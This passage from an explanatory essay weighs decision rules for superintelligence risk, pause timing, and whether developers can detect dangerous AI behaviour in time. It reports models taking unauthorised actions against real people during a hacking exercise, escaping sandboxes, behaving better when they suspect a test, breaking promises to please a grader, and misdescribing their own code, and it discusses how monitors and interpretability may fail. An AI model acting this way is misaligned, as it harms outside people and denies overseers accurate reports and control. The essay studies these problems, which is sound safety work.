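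Loi and colleagues support their claim that distant risks crowd out present ones partly with evidence about funding, such as the $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. But this doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to fighting discrimination. Some measures also help with both kinds of harm. For example, independent inspectors with a legal right of access to AI companies could find a biased hiring system as well as a model that deceived its testers. Loi and colleagues also take long-term risks seriously. They suggest that rights abuses could weaken democracies until they can't cooperate against larger threats, a route to disaster that planners would overlook if they considered only sudden catastrophes.

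### Dangers other than existential catastrophe

Bostrom proposed *Maxipok*, a rule of thumb that people who want to do the most good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Unlike maximin, the rule takes account of probabilities, but it ignores how good the future will be if humanity avoids catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that this omission can lead to harmful decisions.

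In its main example, terrorists have biological weapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would remove the risk. But it would also permanently reduce diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% less valuable. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe without the world government, and *K* the value of the future if people do avoid it. *P*′ and *K*′ are the corresponding figures with the world government. Its overall effect is

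(*P*′ − *P*) × *K* + *P*′ × (*K*′ − *K*).

If *K* is 100, this comes to 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (−5) = −4. The gain in safety adds 1 point and the damage to the future subtracts 5, yet the world government is the better choice under Maxipok.

Maxipok would be a better guide if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. Bostrom has suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation might gradually approach the ideal one. Forethought doubts this, because a dictator with permanent power could discover what was morally right and not care. Different groups might also divide the resources of space and use them very differently, so the future could be partly good.

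A second defence of Maxipok is that the effects of everything except an existential catastrophe eventually fade. Forethought replies that AGI could make political arrangements permanent, because it could enforce a constitution indefinitely and restore itself from backup copies. A dictator might hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then use AGI to rule forever. Forethought thinks some such arrangement is at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct.

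This is a strong objection to judging every policy by its effect on existential risk, but it doesn't justify ignoring that risk. If a pause removed the risk from superintelligence and made the future 5% less valuable, it would be worthwhile whenever the risk was above 5%, which is the median researcher's estimate. Forethought also suggests delaying AGI, perhaps through international agreements, to give people more time to think before they make permanent decisions. A government that accepted this argument could still support a pause, but it would care a great deal about who enforced the pause and whether citizens could later remove those people from power.

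### Safety measures that postpone failure

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne object that safety measures might make the eventual disaster worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to let her fall now and break a few bones.

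Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at the time of that first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Together these premises imply that people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues offer the argument as a puzzle and ask readers to say which premise is false. The argument doesn't apply to safety measures in general, because sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't make it more dangerous later.

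An optimist could reject the first premise and say that safety will improve faster than AI becomes dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because fallible people have to write the rules and build the off switches. Safety also has to be nearly perfect, whereas an AI can do enormous damage without much precision. Even if AI helps defence as much as attack, defenders might fall behind briefly, and the longer AI has been growing, the more damage it could do in that time.

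Others might hope to limit the damage when a failure occurs. Cappelen and colleagues expect the same human weaknesses to hinder this too, and point out that nobody can bring back the dead. But they admit that some measures both prevent failures and limit their damage, as handles fixed to the cliff would help a climber hold on and slow her fall. They are less sure whether the argument works against such measures.

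This argument depends on how likely an early accident is to stop AI development, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that without safety measures, AI soon causes an accident that kills 10,000 people, and the world then stops developing it. With safety measures, there is no early accident, but there is a 10% chance of human extinction later. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths without the measures and 800 million with them, so the measures look like a terrible mistake. If instead the accident has only a 50% chance of stopping development, and AI otherwise kills everyone later, the expected toll without the measures is about four billion, so they are well worth having.

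The argument therefore depends on whether people would stop after an early failure. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their reasoning applies again to each new climb, so it still favours withholding the chalk. This reply works only if the climber starts each climb near the ground. After an accident, AI developers keep what they have learned, so they would probably begin the next attempt from higher up.

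The argument also applies much less to a pause than to safety work that lets development continue. Chalk helps the climber go higher, whereas a pause is like persuading her to come down. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research as one policy that might follow from their argument. A planner who accepted their premises would have reason to distrust, as Nielsen does, safety work that makes AI easier to sell, but could still support capability restraint.

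### Which rules survive the objections

A government that uses maximin alone has no good answer to three of these objections. It can't justify a pause that carries any risk of extinction, it must give in to absurd threats, and it can't say when research has made superintelligence safe enough. These problems arise because maximin ignores probabilities, so milder rules that use at least rough estimates can avoid them. Peterson's second proof is a broader objection, because it applies to any rule that forbids every trade between ordinary benefits and a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophe.

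Thoma's problem of scale is worse for some milder rules than for maximin, which counts even the smallest risk. A government that ignores risks below a threshold must also limit the total risk from a series of decisions, or it may approve many small risks that add up to a large one.

The remaining objections apply even to planners who use ordinary expected value, since they too could overlook present harms, create a permanent tyranny or fund safety work that speeds up the race. These objections are reasons to count more of a precaution's consequences, and they could make a particular pause a bad idea. But someone who puts the risk from superintelligence at 20% can take them all into account and still find a carefully limited pause better than carrying on.

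## Whether dangerous failures will be seen in time to correct them

Two people who agree about how bad extinction would be and how cautious governments should be can still disagree about building superintelligence. This is often because only one of them expects developers to notice dangerous behaviour while they can still correct it.

Barnett and colleagues expect testing and everyday use to reveal AI's faults, and developers to fix them from one version to the next. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that good behaviour will become less informative as AI becomes more capable, because it will get better at working out when people are checking on it. Both views allow for AI misbehaving less and less in tests, so a falling failure rate can't settle the dispute, which is about what AI will do when it thinks nobody is checking.

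### The July 2026 incident and the repairs that followed

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Its staff had deliberately connected the models to the internet and turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. UK AISI found that in 10 of the 122 runs, a model acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. It once used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

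Pre-release tests had not prepared people for this. In June, Anthropic had reported that its automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5. Yet Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs of the exercise. AISI admitted that its own design choices had partly enabled the incident, but told The Record that the behaviour was more extensive and severe than it had anticipated.

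AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In September, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1. Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, escaped less often from a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment. In a sandbox that testers had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

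Barnett and colleagues would predict this pattern. A serious fault appeared in a model too weak to take over, people noticed it, and within four months a new version showed similar behaviour less than a tenth as often. Anthropic still rates the risk as low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees, though he thinks such ratings are ultimately based on "vibes".

Other failures took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, which happened in January, and the company found it only in August while gathering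 records to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare, but one still went unnoticed in the company's own records for about seven months.

Today's AI is also fairly bad at hiding what it does, which has helped developers. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and the models' written reasoning. In one case at OpenAI, a monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for about two and a half hours after that. Rein, who works at METR, expects more capable AI could tamper with the evidence, and wants developers to protect their logs as carefully as any other security-critical system.

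### How suspicion can distort a test

In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This doesn't mean the model believed it was being tested, and a model might behave the same whether or not it suspects a test. But if it behaves better when it suspects one, developers can learn little from a low failure rate about how it will behave when it doesn't.

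Let *s* be the share of scenarios in which a model suspects a test, *t* its failure rate when it does, and *u* its failure rate when it doesn't. Testers then observe

failure rate = *s* × *t* + (1 − *s*) × *u*.

Suppose the observed rate is 3.1%, as it was for Mythos 5.2 in the weakened sandbox. In the worst case the model never fails when it suspects a test, so that *t* is zero and all the failures come from the other scenarios:

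| Share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test | Highest possible failure rate when it doesn't |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 96% | 78% |

These are upper limits, not estimates. If suspicion makes no difference, the rate is 3.1% in every row. AISI also measured its 96% in a different test from Anthropic's sandbox, so the figures don't establish that Mythos 5.2 breaks out 78% of the time when it believes it is unobserved. The table shows only that a 3.1% failure rate rules out little if a model is nearly always suspicious.

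In Anthropic's automated audits, investigators used tools that partly reveal what is happening inside a model. They connected the model's suspicion that it was being tested to a choice it made in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company says little or nothing about how much suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

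Opus 5.5's results are some evidence that the improvement since Mythos 5 is real. It used outside credentials or files in 3.3% of the sandbox scenarios, almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, although it seems to suspect tests less often. If suspicion explained most of the improvement, Opus 5.5 should have done noticeably worse than Mythos 5.2. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two models differ in other ways and nobody has published how often each suspected this test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise evaluations.

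A more direct test is to change what the model believes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models an exercise with a tempting way to cheat, and sometimes told them in an added sentence that the exercise was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards against misuse. The added sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but hardly changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

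A developer who had tested both versions only with the added sentence would have seen cheating fall from 53% to 7%. Without the sentence, it fell only from 57% to 34%. The new version improved, but much less than it seemed to when it knew about the test. The result is very tentative, because peralice did the work in a couple of days and the comparison covers only one exercise. The model's explanations also nearly misled peralice, who at first thought the automated graders had wrongly flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating. peralice then looked more closely and found that the code didn't do what the model had said it did.

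Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, had found a similar pattern earlier. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that models did more covert harm when researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested, and less when they added it.

Suspecting that a situation isn't real can also make a model behave worse, just as people who wouldn't hurt anyone will shoot characters in a video game. After the July incident, AISI's researchers weren't sure how far the models had understood that their actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If Mythos 5 attacked people only because it thought they were imaginary, the incident would be less alarming.

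Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the exercise. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were unsound. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model says it thinks the situation is a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight, because a model that suspects a test may have a reason to behave well that it won't have later.

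### Learning to please the grader

An AI's ability to recognise tests would matter less if it behaved well for the right reasons. In reinforcement learning, a *grader*, usually an automated program, scores the AI's answers. The AI might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. Both can earn identical scores. Similarly, a student who loves history and one who only wants high marks may write equally good essays, but if they hear that the examiner prefers long essays, the one who only wants marks has a reason to pad.

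Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used this idea to test versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks in which the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job. The results show how often each version broke its promise:

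| Stage of training | Model believes grader rewards finishing | Model believes grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found the same tendency in 14 coding tests about trivial style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. When the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leaders, later versions sided more with the grader, while their preferences between other parties changed comparatively little. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for each model.

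An important limit of the study is that these versions of o3 had no safety training, so it shows what training for ability can do by itself, not how OpenAI's finished products behave. The 9% figure could also be a reason for optimism, since the late version usually kept its promise when it believed honesty would be rewarded. But to rely on this, developers would have to reward honesty in every situation, including those where the grader can't tell whether the AI is lying.

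Reward-seeking is a problem for trial and correction because it can persist after the correction. Suppose developers catch an AI lying and train it to stop. It might learn to be honest, or it might learn only to avoid the kind of lie this grader punishes. Both lessons would earn the same score and lower the failure rate, but the AI would stay honest when no grader was watching only if it had learned the first.

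In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, give a mathematical account of why traits spread during training. They predict that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward.

Suppose, for example, that there are 10,000 training exercises, all of the same kind. A trick that works only on that kind can be rewarded 10,000 times, and so can the general habit of working out what the grader wants. If the exercises are instead divided equally among 100 kinds, each specialised trick can be rewarded only 100 times. The general habit can still be rewarded 10,000 times, so it can get a hundred times as much reinforcement as any single trick.

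This is awkward for developers, because they usually correct an AI that has learned the wrong lesson by training it on more varied examples. Varied examples would also strengthen a general habit of honesty if honesty earned high scores on all of them. But wherever fooling the grader scores better, the AI has an incentive to learn to fool it instead.

### Reading an AI's reasoning and looking inside it

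If developers can't trust what an AI does in tests, they can try to watch how it thinks. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second AI can read it and stop the first one if it is planning something harmful. In April 2026 this kind of oversight still seemed to work reasonably well. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research, though the models could distinguish tests from real use to some extent.

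By December, AISI was more worried. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make AI possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In an earlier personal comment, Taylor wrote that people can usually catch AI when it deliberately does something bad, and can usually find a hidden goal that researchers planted in a model. But Taylor added that this may be "easy-mode" compared with what future systems will require.

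Monitors can already miss failures. UK AISI treats its count of models cheating on tests as a minimum because its monitor may overlook some cases. In one case that AISI did catch, staff had accidentally given a model an impossible task. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing system, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but a less conspicuous one might not have triggered the alert.

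*Interpretability* researchers try to work out what a network is doing from its internal activity instead of its words. This can reveal things that the written reasoning leaves out. Højmark and colleagues note that in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, an internal monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither its instructions nor its written reasoning mentioned one. Anthropic's study of Mythos 5's internal activity suggested that the model recognised some of its reckless actions as wrong while taking them.

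Researchers can also use these tools to improve tests, by suppressing a model's suspicion that it is being tested and checking whether it still behaves well. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need enough access to do this themselves. Without that access, they may soon struggle to verify companies' safety claims.

But interpretability can't yet replace good tests. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team is shifting from trying to fully explain neural networks, which has proved difficult, to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text is going better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools. The team knows these tools well and has reason to want them to succeed, but it doesn't consider them reliable enough to be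 a primary line of defence.

### Models that companies hesitate to release

Developers can notice a failure in time and still not know how to correct it. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies reportedly have models that are far more powerful than the ones they sell and that staff have found hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

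OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. It also said, correctly, that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. A model that does research inside the company may have access to valuable computer systems and can help build the next model. The July incident also happened during testing, not after a customer misused a product.

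The report gives each side some support. If the staff are right, people have recognised a danger before the public was exposed to it, as optimists predicted. But the two companies with some of the most safety researchers and the most detailed knowledge of these models would then have systems they don't know how to make safe. Outsiders can't tell how many employees share the worry or how serious the failures were, so the report is better evidence of concern inside the companies than of how dangerous their models are.

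### When people can no longer judge the work

Irving, who puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at about 50%, expects a "phase shift" as AI passes human ability. Until then, people can usually spot and fix a model's errors. Afterwards they increasingly can't, so developers will use models to judge other models' work. They will then use those judgements as feedback to train the next generation, which will judge the one after. An error that no human notices could pass from one generation to the next.

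Using several AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two judges misses 10% of harmful answers. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of harmful answers will get past both. But if the judges are copies of the same model with the same blind spots, the full 10% will get past both, and a model trained on their scores may learn to exploit those blind spots.

Irving's doubts come partly from experience. Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions. When the researchers also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. They could tell from reading the poems that the training had failed. If a superintelligence wrote a research plan that nobody could understand, a similar failure might go unnoticed.

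Irving and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, already disagreed about this when they worked together at OpenAI. According to Irving, Amodei expected that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it became more capable. Irving thinks that could turn out to be true, and that the companies' mixture of training, AI supervision and monitoring could work. But all the evidence so far comes from models that are still below human level in important respects. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists the possibility that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its assessment.

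The shift may not happen all at once, because people can often check work that they couldn't have done themselves. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means translating it into a language that lets a computer program verify every step, however clever the model that wrote it. So mathematicians could keep giving reliable feedback long after AI surpassed them. But no such program can check whether advice is honest or whether a safety plan has left out a danger, and these judgements matter most for alignment.

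### What would change each side's mind

Further low failure rates on tests that models recognise shouldn't change either side's view much. Comparing how models behave when they do and don't suspect a test would be more informative. In peralice's experiment, telling the models about the test lowered Fable 5.1's cheating rate by 4 percentage points and Fable 5.2's by 27. If later, more capable models cheated very rarely, and no more often when researchers suppressed their suspicion, pessimists should worry less. If the gap between cheating rates with and without suspicion kept growing, optimists could no longer cite falling failure rates as evidence that repairs were working.

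Convincing evidence would take a great deal of testing. To be 95% confident that a model fails in fewer than one in a thousand runs where it doesn't suspect a test, researchers need about 3,000 such runs without a failure. If the model suspects a test in 96% of runs, they need about 75,000 runs in all. More realistic tests would reduce that number, and UK AISI has built a tool for this purpose that simulates real working conditions.

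Researchers could also repeat the o3 experiment on finished models that have had safety training. Optimists would have a much stronger case if such models did what their developers wanted even when they believed the grader wanted something else, and if longer training didn't weaken this tendency. If safety training only taught models to give the answers that safety graders like, the pessimists' explanation of good test results would look much more plausible.

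Another useful experiment would be to plant a hidden goal in a model and ask a separate team to find it. Taylor thinks people can usually find such goals today. If they could still find them in much more capable models, including models that knew about the search and tried to defeat it, developers would have more reason to trust their inspections. A falling success rate would be a warning even if no model had yet done any harm.

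Real incidents will provide evidence too, especially about how long people take to notice them. OpenAI's monitors flagged one agent in 15 minutes, while Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in. Optimists should expect long delays to become rarer as monitoring improves. They should be alarmed if a model that had passed its tests did serious harm, hid the evidence and was caught only by luck, because other models might have done the same undetected.

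## What delay costs and whether a pause could be reversed

Researchers need time to run such experiments, and people die in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts the toll from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 people a day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If a safe superintelligence would have saved these people, delaying it for a year means that they die.

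### The break-even point for a year's delay

Suppose that superintelligence will either kill everyone or put an end to death, and count only the people alive today. Let *p* be the risk of extinction if a company launches it now, and *d* the amount by which another year of safety research would lower that risk. If the company launches now, the expected share of people who survive is 1 − *p*. If it waits, 0.75% of people die during the year, and the expected share is 0.9925 × (1 − *p* + *d*). Waiting saves more people when

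*d* > 0.0075 × (1 − *p*) / 0.9925.

A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about three-quarters of a percentage point, or less when the risk is high. A risk of 5% would have to fall to about 4.3%, which means removing a seventh of it in a year. A risk of 50% would only have to fall to 49.6%. So two people who agree about how fast safety research is going can still disagree about a pause because they estimate the risk differently. If a year of research removes a twentieth of the risk, a year's delay is worthwhile for someone who puts the risk at 50% but not for someone who puts it at 5%.

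The calculation is crude. Even a friendly superintelligence would need time to develop treatments and get them to everyone, so some of the 62 million would die even without a delay, and delay would cause fewer deaths than the calculation suggests. The calculation also treats a death at 90 as equal to a death at 9, leaves out everyone not yet born, and assumes that the delay causes no disasters of its own.

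### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom counts years of life instead of lives. He compares humanity, deciding whether to build superintelligence, to a patient with severe heart disease who may die during a dangerous operation but will die without it. Bostrom rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence with a risk *x* of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

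(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. These figures compare launching now with never launching, so they don't show that anyone should accept such risks when they could wait for safer technology.

His next model includes waiting. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p*₀ the initial risk of extinction, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces it. If launch comes after *t* years, a person's expected remaining years of life are

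[1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*)] / *m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*) × [1 − *p*₀ exp(−*rt*)] / *m*₁.

The first term is the time people can expect to live during the wait. The second is the time they can expect afterwards, multiplied by their chance of living until the launch and the chance that it goes well. The total is highest when

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or at *t* = 0 if the formula gives a negative number. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the best waiting times, including these:

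| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay makes sense only when the risk from superintelligence starts high and safety research reduces it at a moderate rate. If the research is very slow, people die waiting while the risk barely falls, and if it is very fast, a short delay is enough.

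However, the model overstates the harm of short waits. A constant death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die in the first year. That is more than three times the real number, which is about 62 million a year by Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day. The rate is too high because most people alive today are fairly young and won't die for decades.

The error greatly changes the best time to launch. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time with Bostrom's death rate is after eight months, when the risk is still almost 19%. With the real rate of 0.75%, the best time is after about 11 years, when the risk is down to 6%. The true wait is slightly shorter, because today's population would age during it and die at a rising rate.

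Bostrom also refines the same example. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait lengthens from eight months to 2.6 years, because distant centuries of life then count for little. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, it is best to launch at once. And if people are somewhat averse to risking the years they already have, the best wait is 1.1 years. He thinks none of these refinements overturns his general finding that modest delays are usually best.

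### A short pause at the end

Safety research may not advance at a steady pace. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" when developers first have an AGI they could deploy. They can then study the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and can use its abilities to speed up safety work. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then diminishing returns. In this version of the model, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years between building AGI and deploying it widely.

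The same assumption can make it worth reaching AGI sooner. In one scenario where AGI would arrive in five years by default, the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years. Bostrom's advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop AGI quickly and then slow down before deploying it fully.

The advice depends on safety research benefiting from an AGI before the AGI becomes dangerous. Developers who keep an AGI in the laboratory while they study it must be able to contain it, and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly already find their strongest internal models hard to contain. If the first AGI could escape or sabotage the research, the most productive months for safety work would also be among the most dangerous.

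Bostrom's model of safety testing has a similar weakness. Each time research cuts the risk by another fifth, developers run a test, and the AI's chance of failing equals its current risk. Developers launch early if the AI keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This works better than fixing a launch date in advance. But a dangerous AI that recognised the tests could pass them all, and developers following this policy would then launch it early.

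No single launch date suits everyone. A woman of 85 might gain from an early launch with a 20% risk, while her healthy granddaughter would do better to wait ten years for a safer one. Bostrom argues that a society that prioritizes its worst-off members should launch sooner, because old, sick or poor people have less to lose and often can't wait. But if people could slow ageing without superintelligence, everyone could wait longer.

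Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations, and he says it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In the discussion under *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a comment that appears to be his says that, all things considered, he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people, though that view might be part of a better one. A critic there fears that people will quote the surgery comparison to argue for acceleration anyway. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, already reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

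### If future people count too

In his 2003 article "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom took into account everyone who might ever live and reached a very different conclusion. As he now summarises it, even a very long delay in technological development can in theory be best if it lowers existential risk.

As a hypothetical example, if humanity could flourish for a billion years, a delay of a million years would take up only a thousandth of that future. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.1 percentage points. On this view, the 62 million people who die each year still matter, but extinction would prevent vastly more lives.

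A delay that long makes sense only if humanity is safe in the meantime. With a 0.1% chance of extinction each year from other causes, humanity would have about a 63% chance of dying out within a thousand years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this background danger against the falling risk from superintelligence. If the background danger is 0.1% a year and the risk from superintelligence falls by 10% a year, planners who care only about humanity's survival should launch it once that risk falls to about 1%.

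The three approaches give very different answers for an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year:

| What planners count | Yearly loss from waiting | Risk at launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life, with Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| Years of life, with the real death rate | 0.75% | 6% | 11 years |
| Humanity's survival | 0.1% | 1% | 29 years |

The result in the last row depends on how dangerous the world is without superintelligence. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that superintelligence could reduce other risks, such as those from synthetic biology, so delay tends to lower the total risk only if AI is dangerous compared with everything else. If the background risk were 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the best wait would fall from 29 years to about eight. Binder also notes that people who care mainly about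 their own survival will accept more risk than is best for humanity, and some of them may run AI companies.

### How much danger faster growth is worth

Superintelligence might also make people much richer, and the economist Charles Jones has studied how much danger that would justify. In his 2024 model, as Bostrom describes it, society chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction each year. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

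In an invented example, each doubling of income brings a 5% risk of extinction, and life at today's income is worth 10 points. For Ana, every doubling adds 2 points. For Ben, the first doubling adds 2 points, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. Ana would accept 14 doublings, which carry a total risk of about 51%. Ben would stop after two, at a total risk of just under 10%, because a third would raise the value of his life only from 13 points to 13.5, too little to justify a 5% chance of losing everything.

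Ben is like someone in a rich country who already has most of what money can buy. But Jones also found that society should tolerate far more risk if AI lets people live longer. More wealth may add little to Ben's life, but another forty healthy years could be worth as much to him as the first forty. So the economic case for hurrying depends more on medical progress than on growth, and a treatment for ageing that didn't require superintelligence would considerably weaken that case.

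### Why waiting is valuable when a mistake is permanent

A company that postpones superintelligence can still launch it after learning that it would be safe, but it can't take back a launch after learning that it was dangerous. Waiting therefore keeps both choices open, which is valuable in itself when people expect to learn more about the danger.

The earlier worked example, with +100 for success, −1,000 for catastrophe and +5 for a safe pause, can show how large this value is. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, launching now was worth 45. Now suppose the planner could instead wait a year, which lowers the value of success from 100 to 97, and then run a test before deciding:

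| What the test can do | Expected value of waiting |
|---|---|
| Catches every dangerous design | 92 |
| Catches half of them | 67 |
| Catches none | 42 |

With a perfect test, she launches in the 95% of cases where the design is safe and pauses in the rest. Waiting is then worth more than twice as much as launching now, even though she thought the risk low enough to accept. Even a test that misses half of the dangerous designs makes the year's wait worthwhile. If the test catches nothing, she loses 3 points and gains nothing. The value of waiting therefore depends on whether tests can reveal dangerous AI, which is disputed, and on whether developers would act on a bad result.

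Delay also has permanent effects, because people will die during it. Those deaths would be some of the people alive now, whereas a catastrophe from superintelligence could kill all of them and prevent future generations from existing. But the argument that waiting keeps both choices open fails if the pause never ends, because waiting would then rule out building superintelligence.

### Whether people would start again

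Grace thinks a society that stopped AI would eventually want it back. In her November 2026 essay, she compares those who fear a permanent stop to people who think their present selves are so much more capable than their future selves that keeping control now is worth making huge sacrifices. She argues that if superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters say, people in 2040 will be able to see that too, and will know more about the risks when they decide.

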